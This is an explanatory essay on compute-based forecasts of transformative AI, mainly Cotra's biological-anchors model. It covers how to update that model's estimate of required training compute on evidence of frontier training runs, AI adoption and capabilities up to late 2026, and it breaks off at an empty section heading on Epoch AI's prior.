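# Updating estimates of the compute needed for transformative AI on the fact that it has not yet arrived

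## Forecasting transformative AI from the compute needed to train it

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose wide use would change the economy about as much as the industrial revolution did. Some forecasters predict when it will arrive by estimating how much computation developers would need to train such a system, projecting how much they will be able to buy each year, and finding the first year in which they could buy enough. They measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform. They write these totals as powers of ten, so 1e25 is a one followed by 25 zeros. A factor of ten is called an order of magnitude, or OOM.

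The approach is older than modern machine learning. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across the board) would arrive in 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Early forecasters mostly asked when a computer as powerful as the human brain would become cheap. In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra also counted the computation needed to find the right program to run on such a computer. In machine learning, that search is the training run, which can take vastly more computation than running the resulting program. Cotra wrote the report as a working draft at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, and called its particular estimates "very much in flux" in the post that announced it, *Draft report on AI timelines*.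 The report nevertheless became the starting point for most later models of this kind.

### Need and supply

The first half of such a forecast is a requirement distribution, a probability distribution over the training FLOP that transformative AI would need, given the algorithms of a stated year. That year is the base year, and Cotra's is 2020. The second half is a projection of what developers can afford, and it has three factors:

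effective compute = spending on the largest training run × FLOP per dollar × algorithmic gain since the base year

Spending times FLOP per dollar gives the physical compute. The last factor represents algorithmic progress, improvements in method that lower the compute needed for a given level of performance. If researchers in a later year need only a tenth of the FLOP that 2020 methods would have needed for the same result, each of their FLOP counts as ten. Effective compute is therefore measured in base-year units, so a forecaster can compare it directly with the requirement distribution.

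Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, summarised the rates that Cotra assumed. Spending on the largest run doubles every two years after 2025, up to a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The price of compute halves about every two and a half years and levels off after six OOM of improvement. Algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, with a limit that depends on the hypothesis. (The efficiency rate turned out much too low, and Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a look back from 2026, blames it for most of the forecast's lateness.)

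Growth in spending, compute per dollar and algorithmic efficiency compounds quickly. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on a training run in 2025 and gets 4e17 FLOP per dollar, for a total of 4e26 FLOP. Over the next ten years, spending doubles five times, a factor of 32, and the price of compute halves four times, a factor of 16. The largest run of 2035 then costs $32 billion and uses about 2e29 physical FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency has doubled every two and a half years since 2020, it has risen by a factor of 64, which brings effective compute in 2035 to about 1.3e31 FLOP. The forecast probability that a transformative system is affordable by 2035 is the share of the requirement distribution at or below 1.3e31 FLOP.

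Repeating this for every year gives a curve. Epoch AI reports that with Cotra's inputs, the probability is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. These figures depend heavily on the supply side. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* keeps Cotra's model but uses the compute prices and spending growth expected by superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests). This gives a probability of about 35% by 2070, whereas with Cotra's own inputs the probability passes 50% in the early 2050s. When asked directly, the same superforecasters gave a median of 3.75% by 2070, so they evidently did not accept the rest of the model either.

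Forecasters can account for algorithmic progress in two equivalent ways. They can keep the 2020 distribution of compute requirements fixed and multiply later compute by the algorithmic gain, or they can count physical FLOP and shift the whole distribution downward each year. Cotra described the second method. She expected distributions for later years to put more probability on low values, possibly on amounts below 1e23 FLOP, which is about what the largest training runs used when she wrote. Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023) uses the first method and defines effective compute as software multiplied by physical compute. It is easy to mix the two methods by mistake. For example, comparing a recent model's physical FLOP with a distribution for 2020 algorithms understates the model's compute on that scale.

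Both methods make the substantial assumption, which Davidson acknowledges, that some amount of compute would have been enough with the ideas of 2020 and that later ideas only reduce that amount. The formula cannot easily represent a discovery that makes possible something no amount of 2020-style training could achieve. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected to Cotra's report partly because he expected a paradigm shift that nobody could express as a multiplier on compute. Astral Codex Ten concluded in 2026 that no such shift had happened yet.

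### What Cotra's distribution is over

A requirement distribution describes a counterfactual quantity. Cotra imagines that researchers keep the architectures and algorithms of 2020 but receive far more compute than anyone then had, the data and training environments they need, and about two to five years to experiment and design the run. The distribution is over the smallest number of training FLOP with which they would succeed in training transformative AI. The years of preparation matter because nobody knows at first how to use a thousand or a million times more compute well. A requirement of 1e30 FLOP therefore does not mean that the first run of that size would work.

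Success means a single trained model that would transform the economy if it were copied and used everywhere. In an interview with Filan about the report, Cotra said she used the date at which such a model becomes affordable as a stand-in for the date of transformative AI, and that the real date could be earlier or later. It might be earlier if several specialised models could together transform the economy before any single model could, or later if there was enough compute but too little data. Marius Hobbhahn, in *disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, guessed that zero to four years would pass between a model becoming affordable and it transforming the economy.

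To estimate the requirement, Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and asked how much compute it took to produce it. There is no single answer, so she built six hypotheses, two of which count biological computation directly. The lifetime hypothesis starts from a brain that performs about 1e15 FLOP per second for 1e9 seconds (32 years), or 1e24 FLOP in total. Cotra centred her estimate about three orders of magnitude higher to allow for the relative crudeness of 2020 methods. The evolution hypothesis counts the computation performed by the nervous systems of all our ancestors and their contemporaries, perhaps 1e25 FLOP per second for 1e16 seconds, or 1e41 FLOP in total.

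The other four hypotheses use a formula for the cost of training a neural network:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, the time in which it processes as much material as a person does in one second. P is its number of parameters, the values that training sets. K × P^α estimates how many data points a model of that size needs; Cotra fitted it to existing results and uses K = 1,700 and α = 0.8 in her examples. H is the effective horizon length, measured in subjective seconds, which is roughly how much experience it takes to tell whether a small change to the model has made it better or worse. H is about a second for predicting the next word, but it might be years for running a company.

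Cotra applies the formula to a model that learns an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person does. She assumes a horizon of one hour (3,600 seconds), 1e11 FLOP per subjective second and 3e9 parameters, and gets about 2e25 FLOP. For a transformative model, her central values are 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and 3e14 parameters. The estimate is proportional to the horizon, H, which could be anywhere between one second and 32 years, so H alone adds nine orders of magnitude of uncertainty. Cotra called H her biggest source of doubt and split the neural network hypothesis into three versions with different ranges of H. The genome hypothesis keeps the brain-like F and a horizon of years but sets the number of parameters equal to the number of bytes in the human genome, about 7.5e8.

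| Hypothesis | Basis of the estimate | Weight | Median requirement (FLOP, 2020 algorithms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lifetime | Brain computation from birth to about 32, adjusted upward | 5% | 1e27 |
| Short horizon | Neural network, horizon of 1 second to 17 minutes | 20% | 1e31 |
| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, horizon of years | 10% | 3e33 |
| Medium horizon | Neural network, horizon of 17 minutes to 12 days | 30% | 3e34 |
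| Long horizon | Neural network, horizon of 12 days to 32 years | 15% | 1e38 |
| Evolution | Computation in animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10% | 1e41 |
| None of these | Requirement above the evolution hypothesis | 10% | none given |

The lifetime median is from before Cotra removed low values from the distributions, which raised it to about 1e28. The weights are her judgement, and she expected other people's to differ. Each hypothesis is a broad distribution, and the requirement distribution is their weighted sum, which Cotra told Filan spans about 22 OOM. The three hypotheses that require the least compute hold 35% of the weight, and the medium horizon brings the total to 65%, so the median of the full distribution falls somewhere in the medium-horizon range. In the last row, Cotra assumed that transformative AI would not come this century, which caps the forecast at 90%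 however fast compute grows.

The low end of a requirement distribution is the part at or near the compute developers have already used in training runs. In Cotra's distribution, it consists mostly of the lifetime hypothesis and the lower tail of the short-horizon hypothesis.

Forecasters do not have to keep these hypotheses. One reader of the draft, commenting under Cotra's announcement, argued that the framework assumes much less than people think, because someone convinced that data is the real bottleneck can put most of the probability on very high compute requirements and replace the rate of algorithmic progress with a rate of progress in gathering data. This works arithmetically, but it also means that the framework does not correct a badly chosen distribution.

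### Two definitions of the target

Cotra defines transformative AI as AI that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast, doubling every two and a half years instead of about every 25. The definition doesn't specify how the system works internally or which tasks it can do. Cotra told Filan that a model could qualify while being somewhat less capable than a person overall, with gaps in some areas and superhuman skill in others.

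Davidson forecasts AGI, which he defines as AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks as well as a human professional. AI could "readily" perform a task if organisations would find it profitable to do the engineering and rearrange the work so that AI could take over, and could finish those adjustments within one year if they made them a priority. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or that the brain does, which includes a plumber's diagnosis of a leak but not the turning of the wrench. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, so he can also describe AI that could readily perform only 20% of tasks by value. He distinguishes performing tasks from automating them, which also requires developers to have enough chips to run the copies needed to replace everyone who now does the work.

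Cotra's and Davidson's definitions are similar enough that Davidson could use Cotra's requirement distribution unchanged, but they differ in what would show that AI had met them. Growth statistics would show whether AI had met Cotra's definition, after some delay. AI could meet Davidson's before most firms had adopted it, because the test is what firms could do within a year. The forecast also depends on how demanding the definition is. Cotra (2022) raised her probability to 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050 in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, partly because she had adopted a less demanding definition of transformative AI.

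### Updating on an observation

A requirement distribution describes what someone believed with the evidence of a certain date. Bayes' rule gives the way to revise it. Let x be the logarithm, to base ten, of the required training FLOP, so that x = 27 means 1e27 and each step of one is an OOM. Let E be an observation, here that transformative AI has not arrived by some date. Then

p(x | E) = p(x) × L(x) / ∫ p(u) × L(u) du

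Here p(x) is the prior, the requirement distribution before the observation, and L(x) is the likelihood, the probability of observing E if the requirement were x. The integral in the denominator adds up prior times likelihood over every possible value u, and dividing by it makes the revised requirement distribution, p(x | E), sum to one.

Suppose the prior puts 10% on the low end of the range, and that transformative AI was certain not to have arrived yet if the requirement is higher, so L = 1 there. If a low requirement would have made its arrival by now certain, L is 0 at the low end, whose probability falls to zero, and every other probability grows by a factor of 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Setting the probability of a range of values to zero and rescaling the rest is called truncation. If there was an even chance that transformative AI would not have arrived yet despite a low requirement,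 L is 0.5 at the low end, whose probability falls to 5.3%. If its absence was certain whatever the requirement, L is 1 everywhere and the distribution doesn't change.

The odds between two high values stay the same in all of these cases. Transformative AI would not be expected yet under a requirement of either 1e31 or 1e38, so their likelihood ratio, the likelihood under one divided by that under the other, is one. The probability removed from the low values is spread over the higher values in proportion to the probability they already had. In a mixture like Cotra's, a hypothesis loses weight only to the extent that it assigned probability to values that the observation makes unlikely.

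The prior and the observation are thus the easier parts of the calculation, and the result depends almost entirely on the likelihood at the low end. This is the probability that transformative AI would not have arrived yet if developers had already used enough compute to train it. It has to account for the whole path from sufficient compute to a visible result, including the years of design that Cotra allowed for and the time that firms take to adopt a new tool. The higher this probability is, the less the absence of transformative AI should reduce the weight on low compute requirements.

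## What frontier models were trained with and how much work they have taken over

How much of the low end the absence of transformative AI can rule out depends on how much compute developers have already used.

### The largest training runs

When Cotra wrote, the largest training runs used about 1e23 FLOP. They included AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy game StarCraft II, and GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Epoch AI has published a table of 33 later models that it believes took at least 1e25 FLOP to train, with a label for how precise it considers each estimate. The table stops in mid-2025. Epoch AI could not rule out that another 22 models also reached 1e25 FLOP.

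| Model | Developer | Released | Training FLOP | Epoch AI's label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AlphaStar | DeepMind | 2019 | about 1e23 | not in the table |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 2020 | about 1e23 | not in the table |
| GPT-4 | OpenAI | March 2023 | 2.1e25 | low precision |
| Gemini 1.0 Ultra | Google | December 2023 | 5.0e25 | low precision |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 3.8e25 | high precision |
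| Grok-3 | xAI | February 2025 | 4.6e26 | high precision |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February 2025 | 6.4e25 | low precision |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May 2025 | 1.5e26 | speculative |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July 2025 | about 5e26 | not in the table |

The figures for AlphaStar and GPT-3 are good only to the nearest OOM. All the figures are physical FLOP, not effective compute.

Grok-3 was the first model that Epoch AI estimated was trained with more than 1e26 FLOP, and Epoch AI projected that there would be about 30 such models by the start of 2027. In September 2026, Epoch AI still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run. Grok 4 used between three and four orders of magnitude more compute than GPT-3 had five years earlier, which fits Epoch AI's estimate that training compute for frontier language models grows about fivefold a year (90% confidence interval of fourfold to sixfold).

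But Grok 4 is from July 2025, and the strongest models of late 2026 are much newer. Another 17 months of fivefold annual growth would bring the record to about 5e27 FLOP. The true figure could well be lower, because growth had slowed among the best models. Most state-of-the-art models of the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). There are also signs that growth has since picked up. Early in 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a post from an AI safety nonprofit, predicted a substantial scale-up during the year, probably mostly in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) calculates that OpenAI's pretraining loss,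 a measure of how badly its models predict text, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. A reasonable guess is that the largest run of late 2026 used between 5e26 and 5e27 FLOP. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question that stays open until June 2027, uses a threshold of 1e27 FLOP.

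The model trained with the most compute is often not the best one. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model but did not seem markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked the other laboratories' algorithmic improvements. If they are right, the absence of transformative AI at 5e26 FLOP is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if the developer with the most compute had also used it best.

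### How outsiders estimate training compute

Few leading laboratories publish these totals. When a developer does disclose the size of the model and of its dataset, the calculation is easy, since training takes roughly six FLOP per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the data:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Meta gave both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, and the formula gives 3.8e25 FLOP.

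Training compute can also be estimated from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed, the fraction of that speed the run achieved, and the run's length in seconds. A cluster of 100,000 chips with a peak of 1e15 FLOP per second, running at 40% of peak for 1e7 seconds (116 days), performs 4e26 FLOP. Epoch AI estimated GPT-4's compute from its hardware and training time, and the Grok models' from similar information plus xAI's public statements. Sometimes the only evidence is a comment about cost. Anthropic's comments suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, from which Epoch AI estimated a range of 1.1e25 to 1.0e26 FLOP, almost an OOM wide.

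When Epoch AI lacks the information to estimate a model's training compute more directly, it infers the compute from benchmark scores. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute using models whose compute is known, then reads off the compute that matches the unknown model's score. Its estimate is the median across benchmarks. To test the method, Epoch AI left out each known model in turn and estimated its compute from the others. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method overestimated the compute of the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2, giving 4.6e24 FLOP when the actual figure was 1.0e24, and underestimated that of Llama 3.1 405B, giving 2.6e25 FLOP.

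An error of a factor of 2.2 is about a third of an order of magnitude, and a factor of five is 0.7 orders of magnitude. Cotra's requirement distribution is so broad that errors of this size barely change how much of it lies below the compute already used. The unpublished training runs of 2026 are a bigger problem. Epoch AI did not apply the benchmark method to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because their scores depend on the compute they use while answering. Its table lists OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro without compute estimates.

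### What the training figure leaves out

Pretraining used to account for nearly all training compute. Developers improve the pretrained model in post-training, much of which is now reinforcement learning, where the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Until about September 2024, according to Epoch AI, most language models used a hundred times more compute in pretraining than in post-training, so ignoring post-training caused an error of only about 1%. New techniques for training reasoning models then made extra post-training unusually valuable. Epoch AI roughly estimates that they let a developer cut pretraining compute tenfold with no loss of performance. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training matches one that previously needed $200 million of pretraining and the same post-training.

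This explains how OpenAI could train GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 and still get a better model. GPT-4o and o3 are another example. They had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage.

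Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. If post-training started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would catch up in eight months, so Epoch AI expected such growth to last little more than a year. Reinforcement learning may by now account for a large part of the compute in a final training run, and an estimate that multiplies parameters by pretraining tokens would miss it. It also isn't obvious whether a model's total should include the compute used to train a larger model that wrote its training data.

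The figure also excludes the compute a model uses when it runs. In a comparison of capability trends, Epoch AI found that progress accelerated at about the time laboratories began using more reinforcement learning and more compute per answer, but it could not cleanly separate their effects. One of its four measures, from a test that allows a model only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. This is consistent with part of the gain coming from letting models work at length. Developers are building for such work, and Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) grew 4.6 times in a year, while computing capacity in general grew 2.6 times.

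Cotra's formula includes the compute used to run a model, measured in FLOP per subjective second, but treats it as fixed for a given model. If extra compute at run time can substitute for training compute, recent models have effectively had more compute than their training totals suggest. Their failure to transform the economy is then evidence against compute requirements up to a level somewhat above those totals.

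Denain and Wu (2026) estimated in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the final runs of released models took 9.6% of OpenAI's research and development spending on compute in 2024. The share was 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax, both Chinese companies. The final runs' share of FLOP may be higher, since experiments use chips less efficiently. A comparison with Cotra's distribution should still leave out experiments, because her estimates cover only the successful run.

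### How much work AI does

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). Among computing and publishing firms, the share is above 60%. Surveys of employees are a better guide than surveys of firms to how much work is involved. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that in the third quarter of 2026, 53% of US employees said they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily. Even the 16% figure doesn't measure how much work AI has taken over, because it includes anyone who has a chatbot polish one email each morning.

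Employment figures show little sign of mass replacement. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, and payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs (HRD America, *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs*, December 2026). The clearest effect in these sources is among young workers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* (August 2026), found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. This gap is large but affects a small part of the workforce, and hiring decisions can open it long before AI can do all of anyone's job.

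Profits have not moved much either. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit was flat at 37%. The question covers effects of any size, so some of these effects may be trivial.

### What the same models can do

The best public models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. Models can do far more on tasks where they can easily check their own progress. In early 2026, for example, Redwood Research had agents work almost unaided on two very large software projects, each of which might take 3 to 30 years of human labour. The agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. They could write tests, run them, and keep fixing whatever failed, so they could recover from mistakes.

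The same agents did worse when they needed judgment. On a hard AI research task, improving something that experts had already optimised, they made as much progress as a strong professional would make in between a few days and a little over a week. They were poor at finding good ideas and deciding which to pursue, and they spent most of their time on small adjustments. Those were the models of early 2026, and later ones are considerably stronger. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, taking about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes.

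AI has produced mathematical results that people had failed to reach for generations. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Independent mathematicians ran several proof-checkers on it and confirmed it the next day. Also on 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. Their solution was stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September. Both problems are among the seven for which the Clay Mathematics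 Institute offered a million dollars each.

Alpöge says he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). AI use is also growing in more ordinary mathematics. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that 25% of mathematics preprints acknowledged using AI in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and that 6% credited it with a substantial contribution.

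Ordinary office work has been harder in some respects. In November 2026, Epoch AI gave six models, including GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, real tasks from its staff's work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

### Whether this is "not yet transformative"

Cotra's definition requires the world economy to grow by about 32% a year, and actual growth has been nowhere near that. (Low unemployment alone would not rule out such growth, since an economy could in principle grow that fast with everyone still employed.) However, her distribution concerns what a model could do if everyone used it, so a good enough model could already exist without showing up in growth statistics if firms have been slow to adopt it. Epoch AI's test of office work is evidence against that, though it covers one small organisation's tasks.

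The share of cognitive work that AI has automated is small. If the 16% of employees who use AI daily had each handed over half of their cognitive work, and nobody else had handed over any, AI would have taken over 8% of the total, counting everyone's work equally. The true share could be higher in places, because the survey misses systems that run without an employee, such as customer-service bots. But few daily users have handed over anything close to half their work.

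Davidson defines AGI by what AI could readily do, allowing firms up to a year to adapt. AI that could readily perform practically all cognitive tasks should match an ordinary employee at a research institute. Current models don't, so it is fairly clear that they fall short of this definition. This is less clear than the verdict on growth, because a firm with a year to build tools around a model would get more from it than a test of current models shows. Redwood Research found that better supporting software made a great difference on very large tasks. Davidson's lower threshold, AI that could readily perform 20% of cognitive tasks by value, is more open to dispute. Current models may have reached it, and adoption figures can't settle the question.

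Some people at the AI laboratories would dispute even the claim that AGI has not arrived. Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, reported that OpenAI's Greg Brockman said at the launch of GPT-6 Astra that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said more modestly that Astra was the automated AI research intern he had wanted. Brockman's statement can be true on a looser definition of AGI, but it is hard to reconcile with Davidson's definition.

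The verdict is most contestable for research. AI has clearly made first-rate discoveries in mathematics, and anyone who had set that as the threshold should say that AI has crossed it. But AI has not fully automated AI research. An AI that worked at the level of an intern would still need supervision, and writing code is only part of the job. Researchers also choose which experiments deserve scarce compute and interpret the results, and Redwood Research found models weak at these tasks. In early 2026, it put the chance of full automation of AI research by the end of 2028 at a little under 30%, about twice its earlier estimate.

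Nobody outside the laboratories can say with much confidence how far AI has progressed between those two thresholds. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, had recently been doubling about every month, but the researchers' output may not have grown in proportion. Forecasters who define transformative AI by growth can treat its absence as a fact, but those who would count the automation of half of AI research have to estimate the probability that it hasn't happened yet. They can therefore remove less probability from the low end of their compute estimates.

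## Two procedures for removing the low end of the distribution

Cotra and Epoch AI have each published a calculation that lowers the probability of small compute requirements because transformative AI has not arrived. Cotra did hers in 2020, when the largest training runs had used about 1e23 FLOP, and Epoch AI did its in 2023, when the record was about 1e25. Both use Bayes' rule, but their likelihoods have different shapes, so a requirement near the record keeps more of its probability in one calculation than in the other.

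### Cotra's argument from the market

Cotra's lifetime hypothesis starts from the computation a brain performs by the age of 32 and adjusts it upward. Even after this adjustment, it implied a substantial probability that transformative AI needed less compute than AlphaStar, which had cost about $1 million to train. It also implied a large probability that a training run costing between $30 million and $1 billion would be enough, which many companies could have afforded. If such a run could produce a transformative model, some company would probably have trained one already, or at least trained models with a massive economic impact, but none had.

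She called this an "efficient markets" argument, after the idea that prices reflect what people know about the value of things. If the lifetime hypothesis was true, then AI companies, and the chips and researchers they depended on, were far too cheap in 2020. AI would also have jumped from adding hundreds of billions of dollars a year to the economy to adding hundreds of trillions, taking world growth from about 3% to about 30% with hardly any stage in between. Cotra thought that if transformative AI had been so close, AI would already have been adding much more value and commanding much higher prices, though she did not believe that markets are always efficient or that progress is always smooth.

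The part about prices no longer works. Companies have since built data centres on an enormous scale, as Astral Codex Ten credits Cotra with more or less predicting, so low investment can no longer be cited as a sign that transformative AI is far off. But there is now better evidence on the other part. In 2020, Cotra had to infer what larger runs would achieve from the fact that nobody had thought them worth paying for. Developers have since carried out runs a thousand times larger than AlphaStar's, so people can look at the results.

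### The calculation

Cotra turned the argument into a likelihood by choosing two end points. She assumed perfect evidence against any requirement below 1e23 FLOP, about what AlphaStar had used, and no evidence against any requirement above 1e27. Between the two she interpolated on the logarithmic scale. With x as the base-ten logarithm of the required FLOP, the likelihood is

L(x) = 0 for x ≤ 23

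L(x) = (x − 23) / 4 for 23 < x < 27

L(x) = 1 for x ≥ 27

She multiplied each of her six distributions by this function and rescaled each to sum to one. Relative to requirements above 1e27 FLOP, a requirement of 1e24 FLOP keeps a quarter of its original weight, 1e25 keeps half, and 1e26 keeps three quarters.

At 2020 prices, if AlphaStar's 1e23 FLOP cost $1 million, then 1e25 FLOP would have cost about $100 million and 1e27 about $10 billion. A likelihood of 0.5 at 1e25 means that, if a $100 million run would have produced transformative AI, there was an even chance that no company would have done it by 2020. That seems reasonable, since $100 million was a lot to spend on one experiment that might fail. A likelihood of one at 1e27 means that no company would have risked $10 billion, which also seems about right. But these are judgements about how companies behave, and Cotra derived neither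 end point from a model. She wrote that she meant to "loosely approximate a Bayesian update".

The procedure removed about 30% of the lifetime hypothesis's probability and about 10% of the short-horizon hypothesis's. Each of the other four lost less than 5%, because little of their probability was on low values.

### Why a hypothesis must lose weight too

The update should change the weights on the hypotheses as well as rescale each distribution. Suppose a forecaster gives hypotheses A and B 50% each. Half of A's probability is below some level of compute, none of B's is, and an observation rules out everything below that level. A has 25 percentage points left and B has 50, so after rescaling, A should have a third of the total and B two thirds.

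If the forecaster instead stretches A's surviving half to fill its old 50%, every surviving value under A doubles in probability while every value under B stays the same. Nothing in the observation justifies this, because it was equally likely under all of the surviving values. The forecaster would in effect be letting A keep the credit for predictions that failed. In general, if hypothesis i had weight w_i and a share s_i of its probability survives, then

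new weight of i = w_i × s_i / (sum of w_j × s_j over all hypotheses j)

Cotra knew this and warned that her charts did not show it, because her plotting software redrew every distribution with the same total area, which made the lifetime hypothesis look taller after it lost its low end. She said that a hypothesis that had lost probability deserved less credence, but she did not use the formula. She set all the final weights by judgement, considering the loss along with everything else she believed about each hypothesis.

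She is not quite consistent about the size of this step. When she assigned the weights, she described the efficient markets argument as almost a factor of two against the lifetime hypothesis, but a 30% loss multiplies that hypothesis's weight by 0.7 before rescaling, which is a factor of about 1.4.

Running the formula backwards gives the weights before the update. If the final weights of 5% for the lifetime hypothesis and 20% for the short-horizon hypothesis include the update, and the other hypotheses lost nothing, then the earlier weights were about 7% and 21%. If the update against the lifetime hypothesis was really a factor of two, its earlier weight was about 9%. Either way, Cotra had most of her scepticism about the lifetime hypothesis before she considered what companies had failed to do. On her figures for each hypothesis, the update removed only about 4% to 7% of the whole mixture.

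### The dispute over the lifetime hypothesis

In online discussions in 2022, the forecaster Daniel Kotajlo and several other readers argued that Cotra's early update against the lifetime hypothesis had been too large. They based this partly on language models that had appeared since her report, such as Google's PaLM, which were impressive enough to suggest that a different training method might achieve far more with the same data and compute. If so, companies might already have had enough compute for transformative AI and lacked only the right method, and their failure to build it would be little evidence about how much compute it needs.

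This argument is weaker than it looks, because Cotra's requirement already assumes researchers have two to five years to design the run. If they could have found the better method in that time, the requirement was low and the critics are right. If finding it would have taken ten years, the method counts as algorithmic progress, which lowers the requirement for a later base year but not for 2020.

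The critics also questioned Cotra's evidence that machines learn inefficiently. Cotra had pointed out that GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens, roughly what a person could read in a hundred lifetimes. OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2, had 200 lifetimes of experience and AlphaStar had 10,000, and none was close to transformative. By 2022, though, large language models could often learn a new task from a few examples in the prompt, which is closer to how people learn. One participant added that the training algorithm might be better than anything evolution could build out of neurons, and that internet text is more varied than one person's experience.

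Defenders of the original estimate replied that bees can also learn from a few examples, so this ability may not indicate much. They also argued that if a brain-sized amount of computation over a few decades were enough for general intelligence and long-term planning, mice and bees could easily have evolved to be planners, yet they did not. Human designs seldom beat natural ones by such a margin, though the defenders conceded that engineers might have managed it in this case.

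Their best point was that models becoming very good at short tasks should not have changed anyone's estimate much, because everyone in the dispute expected it, whether they favoured low compute requirements or high ones. Generalisation from short tasks to long ones with surprisingly little compute would have been stronger evidence, because the lifetime hypothesis makes it much more likely.

Another critic started from ignorance about how much compute is needed. They took 1e41 FLOP, the compute needed to repeat evolution, as a loose upper limit, and spread 85% of the probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the largest training runs of the time and that limit. Each order of magnitude then gets about 5%, so the lifetime hypothesis, which covers about five of them, gets about 25%, five times the weight Cotra gave it. But an even spread is not neutral, because it leaves out the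 evidence about how much data existing models need.

The arithmetic of the previous section shows what the parties were really arguing about. Undoing Cotra's update completely would raise the lifetime hypothesis from 5% to 7%, or at most to about 9%. It could not produce 25%. Nearly all of that gap comes from the prior, so the early update was a poor target. A review posted under *Draft report on AI timelines* aimed better: it called Cotra's framework the best available, but argued that the whole distribution should sit substantially lower, and worried that it would shift downward faster than she projected. (It did.)

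Astral Codex Ten observes that deleting every hypothesis except the medium-horizon one hardly changes the forecast's central estimate, because the high and low hypotheses roughly cancel out. The near-term probability is much more sensitive to the low end. After the update, half of the lifetime hypothesis's probability lies below about 1e28 FLOP, so the hypothesis contributes 2.5 percentage points to the total probability below that level at Cotra's weight and 12.5 at the critics'.

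Astral Codex Ten also goes further than Cotra by ruling out the version of the neural network hypothesis with a horizon of seconds, on the grounds that models can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. This does not justify ruling it out, because Cotra's horizon is a property of the training problem, not the length of the tasks that the trained model can complete. A model trained with short horizons might still become transformative at a larger scale, and the median requirement under that hypothesis is 1e31 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The absence of transformative AI counts against the hypothesis only as training runs approach that level.

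### Where Epoch AI's prior comes from

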